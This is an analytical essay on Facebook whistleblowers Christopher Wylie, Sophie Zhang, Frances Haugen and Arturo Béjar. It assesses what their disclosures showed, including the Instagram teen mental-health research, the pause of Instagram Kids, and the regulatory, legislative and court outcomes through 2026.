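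By 2018 Cambridge Analytica had worked for a winning presidential candidate, and Congress was already investigating Russian use of Facebook in the 2016 election. Both facts made the 2018 story much bigger, but they can't be the whole explanation. The Intercept reported in March 2017, four months after the election, that a Trump campaign affiliate had harvested the data of 30 million users, and that article had little effect.

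Wylie added an insider's account of what the data was for. The Guardian had seen documents in 2015, but nobody from Cambridge Analytica had explained them in public. According to Katyal, Wylie said that harvesting the profiles had been his idea. This admission compromised him as a witness but also made him believable, because it did him no credit. His own company, Eunoia Technologies, had also received some of Kogan's data. The New York Times article, republished by The New Daily as *How Trump consultants exploited the Facebook data of millions* (2018), drew on documents and several former employees and associates. Its reporters also told Facebook that Cambridge Analytica might still have the data it had promised to delete.

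The Observer and The New York Times published on the same weekend, so politicians in Britain and the United States had to respond at once. Facebook tried to preempt the stories. It suspended Cambridge Analytica on the evening of Friday, March 16, four days after the Observer had asked for comment, as *Cambridge Analytica and Facebook* (2018) recounts. It also suspended Wylie's account, which made the company appear to be punishing him for speaking out. On Monday, Channel 4 News broadcast undercover film of Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, discussing bribes and sexual entrapment as ways to discredit politicians.

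All this happened within a few days, so nobody can say how much each part contributed. The 2015 article also made the 2018 scandal worse. It had already alerted Facebook, so the 2018 story was about Facebook's two years of silence as well as a misused app.

### What the disclosure cost Facebook

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, apologised in full-page newspaper advertisements and testified for about ten hours before Congress in April 2018, but declined to appear before the British Parliament. Facebook's share price recovered within two months. Cambridge Analytica suspended Nix the day after the Channel 4 broadcast and filed for bankruptcy in May. Nix was later disqualified from running British companies for seven years. Wylie deserves part of the credit for the firm's collapse, but the undercover film would have badly damaged it on its own.

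The FTC (2019) announced the $5 billion penalty in July 2019. It was by far the largest privacy penalty any company had faced, though Facebook took in that much in a little over a month. A 20-year order requires an independent privacy committee on the company's board and a privacy review of every new or changed product. Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company is complying, and can face criminal penalties for a false certification. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. The dissenters thought it left Facebook's business model intact and let its executives off too lightly.

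The disclosure probably caused this penalty. The FTC confirmed its investigation nine days after the newspapers published, and the sharing of friends' data was central to its case. But the size of the penalty depended on an older settlement, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for deceiving consumers the first time. Facebook had been under an order since 2012 not to mislead users about privacy, and the FTC could penalise it for breaking that order.

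Facebook also agreed to pay the SEC $100 million, without admitting or denying the charges, according to the agency's announcement, *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019). The SEC alleged that Facebook had kept telling investors its users' data "may" be misused when it knew this had already happened. The agency's case depended on the 2015 article almost as much as on Wylie, because Facebook had learned of the misuse from that article.

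Private lawsuits took longer. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, agreed to pay $725 million to settle a class action by American users. Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other directors and officers to recover what the scandal had cost the company, and settled in July 2025 on the second day of the trial. The defendants agreed to pay Meta $190 million, far less than the $8 billion the shareholders had sought.

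The disclosure did less to change the practice. By 2015, Facebook had already stopped most apps from collecting data the way Kogan had, although the FTC alleged that some kept access until at least June 2018. Europe had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016. Campaigners had begun collecting support for a ballot measure similar to California's 2018 privacy law before Wylie spoke, but the text of the law cites Cambridge Analytica as a reason for passing it.

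### How powerful was Cambridge Analytica?

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating the political use of personal data in 2017, before Wylie went public. It fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old law. Its staff then examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to work out what Cambridge Analytica had done, and the ICO (2020) reported the results in a letter to Parliament.

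The ICO's letter undercut Cambridge Analytica's reputation. The firm had built its models mainly with free, widely used software and showed no sign of secret technology. Its claim to hold over 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million Americans appeared to be exaggerated, and its own staff doubted what their bosses told the public. The models had some success with people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The ICO also found that the data Kogan gave the firm could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because it concerned American voters.

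Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope and that Brexit supporters had presented it as a general acquittal. The letter did not fully clear Cambridge Analytica, since the ICO confirmed that the firm had bought the Facebook data and handled it carelessly. The ICO also suspected that campaigns had used the data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election. NPR (2018) reported that Cambridge Analytica denied using it for Trump, and the ICO could not trace specific data to any part of a campaign.

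Wylie was therefore right about the harvesting, but there is little evidence for his more dramatic suggestion that the firm had built a psychological weapon. The penalties punish the misuse of data and misleading statements about it, so they stand whether or not the advertisements changed anyone's vote. But the suggestion of a weapon made the story frightening, even though it was the weakest part, and the scandal might well have been smaller without it.

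### Sophie Zhang's warnings

Zhang's job at Facebook was to catch fake likes and comments, most of which were commercial spam. In her spare time she looked for political ones and found manipulation networks in about 25 countries. In Honduras, someone who managed the president's official page also ran hundreds of fake Pages. Facebook intends Pages for businesses and public figures and lets one person run many of them, but these had human names and photographs, so their likes looked like support from ordinary citizens. In Azerbaijan, the ruling party used thousands of Pages to harass the opposition.

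Zhang escalated the Honduran case as high as Guy Rosen, the vice president responsible for the platform's integrity. Facebook took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half to remove the network, which came back immediately. Zhang told the UK Parliament that colleagues agreed the situation was terrible but disagreed about how much priority it deserved (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook whistleblower Sophie Zhang testifies to UK Parliament*).

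Zhang doubted that Facebook left the networks of fake accounts up to protect its profits, since they were a minuscule part of activity on the site. She thought the main reason was the time it took to remove them, with politics perhaps playing a part. The people who decided how to enforce Facebook's rules were also responsible for good relations with politicians. Fake accounts tied directly to a political leader were often harder to remove than others, so a government could be more likely to keep its fake accounts if it didn't hide its connection to them.

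Facebook dismissed Zhang in September 2020. The official reason was poor performance, according to her farewell memo, which the Social Science Research Council excerpts. She acknowledges that the company did not expect her to do the political work. She refused about $64,000 in severance because it came with a non-disparagement agreement. On her last day she posted the 7,800-word memo to an internal forum (Ortutay, 2021, *Facebook whistleblower*). Facebook deleted it and got her web host to take down a password-protected copy.

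Zhang had not meant the memo for the public. BuzzFeed News, which published parts of it that month after someone leaked it, reported that she feared for her safety and did not want to disrupt Facebook's preparations for the US election. In April 2021 she went on the record with the Guardian for a series of articles. That October, two weeks after Frances Haugen's testimony to Congress revived interest in Facebook whistleblowers, Zhang appeared before a parliamentary committee on Britain's draft Online Safety Bill.

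Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it investigated each issue carefully before acting or making public claims. Rosen replied on Twitter that Zhang was describing fake likes, which he said were not among the most urgent threats. After the Guardian series, the company said that it fundamentally disagreed with Zhang and that it had removed more than 100 manipulation networks.

Rosen's argument has some merit. Any company has to choose which abuses to tackle first, and Zhang herself told Parliament that real people spread most misinformation, while fake accounts mostly post things that would otherwise be harmless. His argument is weaker for Azerbaijan, where the Pages were harassing government critics. A company with Facebook's revenue could also have hired more investigators.

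Zhang's clearest success came from reporting internally. Facebook first removed the Honduran network in 2019, before any journalist had her account. It removed the Azerbaijani network in October 2020, a month after her memo leaked and more than a year after she had reported the network. The leak may have hurried that decision, but the timing is the only evidence for this, and the network was active again by June 2021. Zhang warned Parliament that a law about harm in Britain would do little for Hondurans. She also warned that requiring companies to report the problems they find gives them a reason to stop looking. The Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, is still mainly about users in Britain.

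### Why the results differed

Zhang was also a named insider with documents, so having one was not enough to shake Facebook. Such a source may still be necessary, because the articles of 2015 and 2017 had none and achieved little.

The legal differences between the cases are a better explanation. Wylie's disclosure led regulators to violations of an FTC order, misleading statements to investors and breaches of British data protection law. Zhang's showed that Facebook was slow to enforce its own rules abroad, which no regulator had clear power to punish. It probably also mattered that many of the people in Kogan's data were constituents of the legislators who questioned Zuckerberg. Hondurans and Azerbaijanis could not vote in American or British elections, and their own governments were unlikely to complain.

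Wylie's story was also simpler to tell. Facebook had lost control of people's data and kept quiet about it. Zhang described overworked staff who agreed with her but did too little. Her evidence also came out in two instalments seven months apart, the first against her wishes.

Two cases can't show how much each of these differences mattered. By 2021 the public had also heard three years of Facebook scandals and may have been harder to shock. The legal explanation has the best support, because the FTC and the SEC had to name the rules that Facebook had broken. The explanation that the victims were American is more of a guess. Testing it would require a disclosure that Facebook had harmed foreign voters and, in doing so, broken a rule an American regulator could enforce.

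## What did Frances Haugen disclose, and why was Instagram Kids paused?

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left the company in May 2021. Slides about how teenage girls felt when they used Instagram, which Facebook owns, drew the most attention. The Wall Street Journal reported on them on September 14, and thirteen days later Facebook paused its plans for Instagram Kids, a version of the app for children under 13. The leak is probably the main reason Facebook paused the plans when it did, although 44 attorneys general had been asking it to drop the product since May. The slides are weaker evidence that Instagram harms teenagers than most of the coverage implied.

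### Three routes at once

Haugen had worked on search and recommendation systems at Google, Pinterest and Yelp. In her written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she said she joined Facebook in 2019 because the internet had radicalised someone close to her. She led product work on civic misinformation and later moved to counter-espionage. Facebook broke up its civic integrity team in December 2020, soon after the US presidential election, and Haugen decided to become a whistleblower while she still worked there.

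Haugen had never worked on Instagram or child safety, as Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone pointed out while she was testifying, according to NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021). She could read the teen research because Instagram's researchers had posted it on the company's internal message board. Stone had a fair point about her authority to interpret the findings, but it mattered less than if she had been relying on memory, because Facebook accepted that the research was genuine and soon published two of the slide decks itself.

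In the spring of 2021, Haugen contacted John Tye, a founder of Whistleblower Aid, which represents whistleblowers for free. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC and gave Congress redacted copies of the documents. Haugen also gave the material to the Journal, and a consortium of other news outlets received it in October.

Haugen began meeting members of Congress in late summer, among them Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, who led the Senate subcommittee on consumer protection. In August the two senators asked Mark Zuckerberg for the company's research on young people's mental health. They may already have known what it contained. Facebook sent back six pages that included none of its own studies. When the Journal published those studies a few weeks later, the senators could question the company about its written refusal to share them.

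### A safety problem as a securities complaint

Haugen faced much the same difficulty as Sophie Zhang, since no US law limited how bad an app could make a teenager feel. Her lawyers relied instead on the law governing what public companies tell investors. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* reproduces their central allegation, that Facebook had made "material misrepresentations and omissions" in its filings, its testimony to Congress and its statements to the public.

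Each complaint compared Facebook's public statements with its internal research. The lawyers therefore had to show that Facebook had described its products in a way it knew was misleading and that investors would have cared, but not that Instagram had injured anyone. The SEC had already penalised Facebook on similar grounds after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

A public company can generally withhold information from investors unless its silence makes something it has said misleading or a specific rule requires disclosure. Tye said that a company must not lie to investors "or even withhold material information", which overstates the duty to disclose. The information must also be material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. The firm noted that Haugen's complaints mostly concerned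 risks to Facebook's reputation, where materiality is harder to show than for a false profit figure.

The complaints argued that people who learnt of the dangers would use Facebook less, reducing its advertising revenue, and that some investors would refuse to own its shares. A commentary from Thomson Reuters called this a fairly speculative future harm. That criticism seems right for the complaint about teenagers, but two others concerned money more directly. One alleged that Facebook had exaggerated the audience for its advertisements by counting people with several accounts more than once. Another said that Apple had threatened in 2019 to remove Facebook's apps from its store because traffickers were using them to sell domestic workers. Facebook had known about the problem before Apple complained, according to an internal report quoted by DW. Removal from Apple's store would have mattered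 to any shareholder, yet these allegations got far less attention than the teen research.

### Ranking, exemptions and other countries

In 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, giving extra weight to comments and shared posts. Its researchers later found that links tended to get more traffic if they provoked more negative comments. Facebook told CBS News that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed. That is a good response to the claim that Facebook created the country's divisions, but it does not address the narrower finding that the ranking system rewarded posts that made people angry.

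Facebook's XCheck program gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users an extra review before the company enforced its rules against them. It covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone defended it as a way to enforce policies accurately on content that needed more understanding. That aim is reasonable when a mistaken removal could silence a head of government. But Facebook was reviewing less than 10 percent of the content the program covered, and according to an internal report, some users could break the rules without consequences.

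Haugen's documents on other countries support Zhang's complaint that Facebook neglected users outside its richest markets. The company lacked software to detect abusive posts in Hindi and Bengali, so it never flagged much of the anti-Muslim material circulating in India. Its staff also said it acted against a worryingly low share of hate speech in Afghanistan. Facebook replied that it had invested heavily in safety and that nobody had an exact solution to such problems. By 2021 it had added detection in Hindi and Bengali.

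### How "one in three teen girls" was measured

The most quoted line in the documents was a slide headline from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." It came from a survey of 22,410 Instagram users in several countries, most of them adults. Each person answered six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random from a longer list, about problems they had experienced in the past 30 days, on Instagram or elsewhere. Anyone who answered yes to any of them then answered follow-up questions about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

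This design shrank the sample at every step. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the follow-up questions on body image, according to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the slides as published with the company's comments. About a third of those girls, fewer than 50, said Instagram made things worse. The headline also omitted that all the girls who answered had already reported a problem with body image, so it should have referred to one in three girls who felt bad about their bodies.

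*What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, by Facebook's head of research (Raychoudhury, 2021), reports girls' answers about several problems. Each percentage below refers only to girls who had reported that problem.

| Problem reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | about 13% |
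| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

The complaint to the SEC cited 13.5 percent for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which CBS News presented as a share of teenage girls on Instagram. The table suggests that it was a share of the much smaller group who had reported such thoughts. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) was more careful than many retellings of it. It reported that 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse "when they felt bad about their bodies", and it included the researchers' warnings about small samples and unclear causes. The word "toxic" in its headline was harder to justify.

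The Journal's figures on suicide came from another project, the Teen Mental Health Deep Dive. Its researchers held focus groups with 40 teenagers in London and Los Angeles, followed up with eight of them by video, and surveyed about 2,500 Instagram users in Britain and the United States. They chose the focus group participants partly for having experienced problems such as low self-esteem or loneliness. The claim on one slide that teenagers blamed Instagram for increases in anxiety and depression also came from the focus groups.

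The Journal reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced them to Instagram. Only 16 people had said this, about 0.6 percent of those surveyed. The researchers had calculated the higher percentages after leaving out everyone who reported no problems and everyone who said none of their problems had started on Instagram. Facebook says in its notes on the slides that leaving out the second group alone roughly doubled the estimates. Even 0.6 percent would be a serious matter if it held across Instagram's many millions of young users, but the sample did not represent those users, so the survey cannot establish whether it does.

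### What the research could show

Raychoudhury mainly argued that on 11 of the 12 problems covered by one slide, all except body image, more girls said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt. She wrote that the researchers had highlighted the worst results on purpose to find things to fix. She also stressed that they had measured what teenagers believed and had not tested whether Instagram caused their problems.

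The two parts of this defence conflict. If the survey was too small and subjective to show that Instagram damages girls' body image, it cannot show that Instagram relieves their loneliness either. Facebook was entitled to point out that the Journal had emphasised the bad results, but the good results Facebook listed came from the same unreliable answers.

Independent researchers disagreed about how much the slides added. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that most teenagers will agree that social media is bad for them when asked, because they have heard it so often. Her study of about 2,100 adolescents found little or no connection between technology use and several measures of distress. Vicky Rideout, who studies young people and media, found in a nationally representative survey that 43 percent of respondents usually felt better after using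 social media when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, while 17 percent felt worse. Her figures are self-reported, like those in the slides, but come from a much better sample. She thought the effects, good and bad, might be larger for a small group of severely depressed teenagers.

The psychologist Christia Spears Brown took the opposite view in *Facebook has known for a year and a half* (2021), arguing that researchers did not need Facebook's suppressed findings to know that Instagram could harm girls. Angela Guarda, who directs the eating disorders program at Johns Hopkins Hospital, told the Journal that social media played a role in the disorders of about half her patients. Odgers and Guarda could both be right, because an app may do little to the average teenager and still make an existing illness worse, and a study of averages could easily miss this.

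Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022) examined that project's slides as academic work in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health*. They could not tell how some of the charts combined two separate questions, and the slides did not describe the procedures in any detail. They still found the slides useful for identifying what to study next, which is close to how Facebook says it used them.

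Facebook's rebuttal focused on the two decks it published, but Haugen had also copied larger studies. Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary by a group that campaigned against Instagram Kids, describes a February 2021 survey of 50,590 people in ten countries. Among teenage girls, 37 percent said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance, compared with 26 percent of all respondents. The objection that a finding reflects the opinion of only 150 girls doesn't apply to this survey, though its results are still self-reported.

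The leaked documents also described an experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the surveys. In a test called Project Daisy, Facebook hid the number of likes on posts. According to Fairplay's summary, this reduced negative comparison with others by about 2 percent. The Journal reported that Facebook saw no change in overall wellbeing. The experiment tested only one feature, so it is weak evidence about Instagram as a whole, but it doesn't support the idea that Facebook had found a simple fix and refused to use it. Executives still argued for offering the feature, partly because parents and the press would take it as a sign that Instagram cared.

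The documents are stronger evidence of what Facebook knew and chose not to share. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that the research he had seen showed social apps could have positive effects on mental health. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that its effects on teenagers' wellbeing were probably "quite small". Both statements are defensible for the average user, and the surveys contained many positive answers, but neither man mentioned that Facebook's researchers had repeatedly identified a group of girls who felt that Instagram made things worse. Facebook told the senators in August that it kept its research confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff. That concern is reasonable, since a company that expects its research to reach the press may commission fewer studies, but Facebook could have protected those discussions and still given the senators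 a summary.

Haugen went further in her testimony, saying the documents proved that Facebook had repeatedly misled the public and chose profit over safety every day. The documents do show that Facebook told the public less than it knew, but they don't establish a single motive for thousands of decisions, and some of the decisions they describe were difficult.

### The six months before the pause

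Instagram does not allow children under 13 to hold accounts, but many do so by lying about their age. Facebook gave this as its reason for building a separate product for them.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 18 | An Instagram vice president tells staff that the company will build a version for children under 13, and BuzzFeed News reports the plan |
| May 10 | Attorneys general from 44 US states and territories urge Zuckerberg to abandon it |
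| August | Facebook declines to give senators its research on young users |
| September 14 | The Journal publishes its story on the teen research |
| September 27 | Mosseri announces the pause |
| September 30 | Facebook's head of safety testifies to the Senate |
| October 3 | Haugen identifies herself on the television program 60 Minutes |
| October 5 | Haugen testifies to the Senate |

Mosseri confirmed in March that Instagram was exploring the idea, as MacRumors' *Facebook Is Developing a Version of Instagram for Children Under 13* (2021) reported. Campaigners and members of Congress objected at once. The attorneys general raised cyberbullying, online predators and what they called Facebook's "checkered record" of protecting children, according to Arab News' *Instagram pausing Instagram Kids after pushback*. Instagram continued the work despite these objections.

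Mosseri defended the leaked research in his interview with the Journal, so he already knew that the newspaper had the slides. He still said the children's product was going ahead, which means that learning of the leak was not enough to change his mind. In the thirteen days after publication, senators announced an investigation and the Senate Commerce Committee called a hearing on Instagram and mental health. Facebook paused the project three days before that hearing.

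In *Pausing 'Instagram Kids' and Building Parental Supervision Tools*, Mosseri (2021) said Facebook wanted time "to work with parents, experts, policymakers and regulators, to listen to their concerns". He did not give the leak as a reason, though he acknowledged that the Journal's reporting had raised many questions and said he disagreed with it. He denied that the pause was an admission "that the project is a bad idea", and argued that parents would be better off with a version they could supervise than with an app that tried to guess a child's age. The product would have been ad-free, for children aged 10 to 12, and would have required a parent's permission.

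His reasons may well be sincere, but they don't explain why Facebook paused the project in September. Parents, experts and regulators had been voicing concerns since the spring, and Facebook could have paused in May to listen to the attorneys general. In September the Journal published the research and the Senate responded, and there is no sign that Facebook had planned a pause before then. The leak probably caused the pause, or at least brought it forward. But the slides concerned teenagers and adults, so they could not show how a supervised product would affect a ten-year-old. They damaged the project by making it much harder for Facebook to ask parents and politicians to trust it.

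The earlier opposition mattered too. By September, critics already had a well-known product to attack, and a large, bipartisan group of officials was asking Facebook to drop it. Without them, the same slides might have led to a hearing and some new settings for teenagers while Instagram Kids went ahead. Even without the slides, the attorneys general might eventually have stopped the project, since any of them could have sued. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, called the pause a step in the right direction but insufficient (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Releases Statement on Paused Instagram Kids Development*, 2021). She feared that a children's version would draw in many who had not yet used social media. Four Democrats in Congress, including Blumenthal, demanded that Facebook abandon the product.

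Haugen's public appearances cannot have influenced the decision to pause Instagram Kids, because she was still anonymous when Facebook made it. Christopher Wylie had helped the public understand what Cambridge Analytica's data was for, but the teen slides needed less explanation because Facebook had written them and vouched for them.

### The two hearings

The day before the September 30 hearing, Facebook gave Congress the two annotated slide decks and then published them. Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, testified at the hearing. Michigan Public reported that Blackburn told her the company had known about sex trafficking on its platform and done nothing, and that Facebook maintained critics were taking its research out of context.

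Ten Republican and seven Democratic senators attended Haugen's testimony on October 5, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Protecting Kids Online* (2021). She compared Facebook to the tobacco industry and asked Congress to regulate it. Her most practical request was to give outside researchers full access to the company's data, because outsiders could not otherwise check what Facebook said about its products. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford researcher whose work Facebook executives often cited in their defence, had made a similar request in the Journal's article. Rideout thought the tobacco comparison was a distraction, since the evidence against social media was much weaker and cigarettes have no comparable benefits. But weak evidence is a reason to give researchers the data, so her objection counts less against Haugen's request for access than against the comparison.

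Zuckerberg replied that many of the claims made no sense and that most people at Facebook did not recognise Haugen's description of the company. He also said that Congress was the right body to weigh one social good against another. Haugen repeated her case to a House subcommittee on December 1. In February 2022, her lawyers filed two more complaints with the SEC, about misinformation on climate change and Covid-19.

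### Whether Instagram Kids came back

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has never launched Instagram Kids, though it does not appear to have formally cancelled the project. In September 2024 it introduced accounts with built-in protections for teenagers, as CBS News reported in *Meta launches Instagram for teens to address social media concerns*. Its newest product for young people is a messaging app, also for teenagers, which Hutchinson (2026) describes in *Meta launches messaging app for teens*. Instagram still removes accounts that it believes belong to children under 13.

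The problem Mosseri said Instagram Kids would solve still exists. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that tens of thousands of children under 13 were using Instagram (Gupta, 2026, *Instagram uses 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on under‑13 users' safety*). This gives some support to Mosseri's argument that children would be on the app whether or not Facebook built a version for them. But Béjar also said that Meta set its employees no goals for finding underage users, even though it had systems for detecting fake accounts. Meta could have done more to find those children without launching a new product.

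## What has Haugen's disclosure changed since 2021?

Frances Haugen asked Congress in 2021 to regulate Facebook, and Congress has still not passed the main bill that followed. Her documents have had much more effect in the courts. State attorneys general began investigating the company, now called Meta, within ten weeks of the first Wall Street Journal article, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Haugen probably caused that investigation, but she deserves less credit for the two jury verdicts against Meta in March 2026, because other people supplied much of the evidence.

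### The Kids Online Safety Act

Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the senators who had led the hearings on Instagram, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. Blackburn's office (2026), in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage*, traces the bill to the Journal's reporting and five subcommittee hearings. The two senators had asked Facebook for its research a month before the leak, so they might have written a bill anyway. But the harms the bill covers include eating disorders, depression and anxiety, which are close to the subjects of the leaked slides.

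The bill would give platforms a "duty of care" towards minors, requiring them to take reasonable steps to reduce harm from design features such as endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026). It would also require independent audits and research into social media companies, which would partly meet Haugen's request to let outsiders check Facebook's claims about its products.

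The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own KIDS Act, 267 to 117. That bill calls for platforms to have "reasonable policies" on harms such as violent threats, sexual exploitation and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). It omits the Senate bill's duty of care, the part closest to what Haugen's documents described. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, defended it as a minimum that lets states pass stricter laws, including ones with a duty of care.

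The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a new version of the Senate bill on August 5 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The two chambers still have to agree on a text. The Record said the bill was unlikely to pass before the midterm elections but could pass in the session that follows them. Congress had not enacted either bill by early December, and both will expire unless it does so before the new Congress meets in January.

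Free-speech groups have a serious objection to the duty of care. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that it lets the government treat lawful speech as dangerous to minors (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Supporters reply that the duty concerns design. That reply is convincing for late-night notifications but less so for eating disorders, where the harm depends partly on what the posts contain. A cautious company might remove posts in which people describe their recovery along with posts that encourage the illness.

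The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the House bill would require platforms to find out which users are teenagers. It expects companies to rely on driving licences, passports and facial scans, so adults would lose some privacy too. This problem would be hard to avoid in any law that makes platforms treat teenagers differently.

### Laws that Europe had already drafted

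The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021. Both proposals came before Haugen's disclosure, so it did not prompt them, but she gave evidence to legislators working on both.

The Commission's draft already required the largest platforms to assess the risks they created and to share data with approved researchers. In November 2021 Haugen urged a committee of the European Parliament to write strong rules and warned it not to exempt news publishers from moderation, because people spreading disinformation would pose as publishers. Parliament rejected such an exemption two months later. Her warning may have helped, but other critics had made the same argument, and members might have voted the same way without her. A separate 2024 media law gave publishers some of the protection she had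 opposed.

The right to study platforms' data matters more to Haugen's case, and it has been slow to produce results. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain even public data.

In Britain, Haugen appeared before the joint parliamentary committee on the draft Online Safety Bill a week after Sophie Zhang. The committee drew on her evidence in its report that December, and recommended legal protection for whistleblowers who take evidence of breaches to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Haugen had objected that the draft left out paid advertising. The 2023 Act covers fraudulent advertisements, but banks and consumer campaigners had lobbied hard for that change. Her evidence made it easier to argue for a strong law, but no major clause seems to exist because of her.

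### How a leak led to court-ordered disclosure

In November 2021, a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. Eight states led the investigation, which followed the newspaper reports on Facebook's research, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

State consumer protection laws generally let attorneys general demand documents and sworn answers from a company before suing it, so they don't have to rely on what a newspaper prints. The leaked research gave them a reason to use that power, because it suggested that Facebook's public statements had misled parents. They could also learn from it which teams and projects to ask about.

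In October 2023 attorneys general from 41 states sued Meta, most of them together in a federal court in California. They accused it of designing features to addict children, hiding the risks and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. A judge will usually dismiss such a suit early if the complaint offers only suspicions. If the suit survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents on request and witnesses must answer questions under oath.

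Thousands of families also sued, as did school districts. Haugen's evidence had helped many parents connect their children's problems with social media, according to Pascual (2026), in *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents*, an interview for El País. Federal judges grouped many of the cases so that the plaintiffs could share the documents they obtained.

Haugen left with about 21,000 documents, by El País's count, all files she could open at work. Legal discovery also reached executives' messages and research that she did not make public. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Facebook asked people to stop using its main app. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The filings alleged that Meta then ended the study and kept the results to itself. Meta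 said it stopped because the method was flawed.

Project Mercury comes closer to showing cause and effect than the slides about teenage girls, which recorded only what the girls believed. But it relied on self-reports, and the participants knew they had given up Facebook, which could have affected their answers. The study also examined only Facebook, so it provides little evidence about Instagram, the app that alarmed most parents.

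Discovery produces far more documents than one employee can copy, but an insider's copies are useful partly because the company did not choose them. In discovery, the company's lawyers search the files first and may withhold confidential legal advice. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversaw the states' case, raised concerns about how Meta was handling such material, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

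### Arturo Béjar's survey

Arturo Béjar, the former engineering director who testified about underage users, gave the states some of their clearest evidence. He had left Facebook in 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant on Instagram, after his teenage daughter began receiving unwanted sexual messages there. In 2021 his team asked more than 230,000 users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, about one in eight reported receiving an unwanted sexual advance.

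Meta's public reports gave a much more comforting picture because they estimated how often people viewed posts that broke the company's rules, which was a tiny share of all views. But a message can upset a 14-year-old without breaking any rule, and a single message may be enough. Meta replied that surveys and counts of rule-breaking posts measure different things. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the company published only the more reassuring figures. The states made that selective publication part of their case.

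The survey was also better evidence than the slides in one respect, because teenagers reported whether a particular thing had happened to them that week, which they could judge more reliably than whether Instagram had made them anxious. The survey could not show how much lasting harm those experiences did.

Béjar sent his findings to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives on October 5, 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate. He went public two years later, first in the Journal and then before a Senate subcommittee. At the states' trial in August 2026, he said that Meta had consistently put profits ahead of safety in designing its products. His survey is better evidence that Meta knew about the harm than that it put profits first. The claim about profits rests more on his own judgement.

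Béjar gathered his figures and warned executives independently of Haugen, and he might have spoken out without her. But when he spoke out, the attorneys general had already been investigating Meta for two years and could use his evidence.

### Two verdicts in March 2026

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta separately in December 2023, after state investigators posed as children, opened accounts, and recorded the sexual messages and material they received. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and put minors at risk. The jury set the penalty at $375 million.

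During New Mexico's trial against Meta, jurors asked whether they would see the documents Haugen had leaked, according to *Haugen's Meta leak palpable in New Mexico trial, despite her not testifying* (Hughes, 2026). The jurors thought her documents might matter, but their question doesn't show that the documents decided the case. New Mexico's central complaint was that Meta exposed children to sexual exploitation, which had little to do with the slides on body image, and the state had its own undercover evidence. Haugen told El País that this made the case different from the others.

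A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for a 20-year-old woman's depression and anxiety. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Haugen said in WGLT's *A Facebook whistleblower sees real change coming for social media accountability* (2026) that the money was trivial for either company, but that another 1,600 plaintiffs were waiting in Los Angeles alone.

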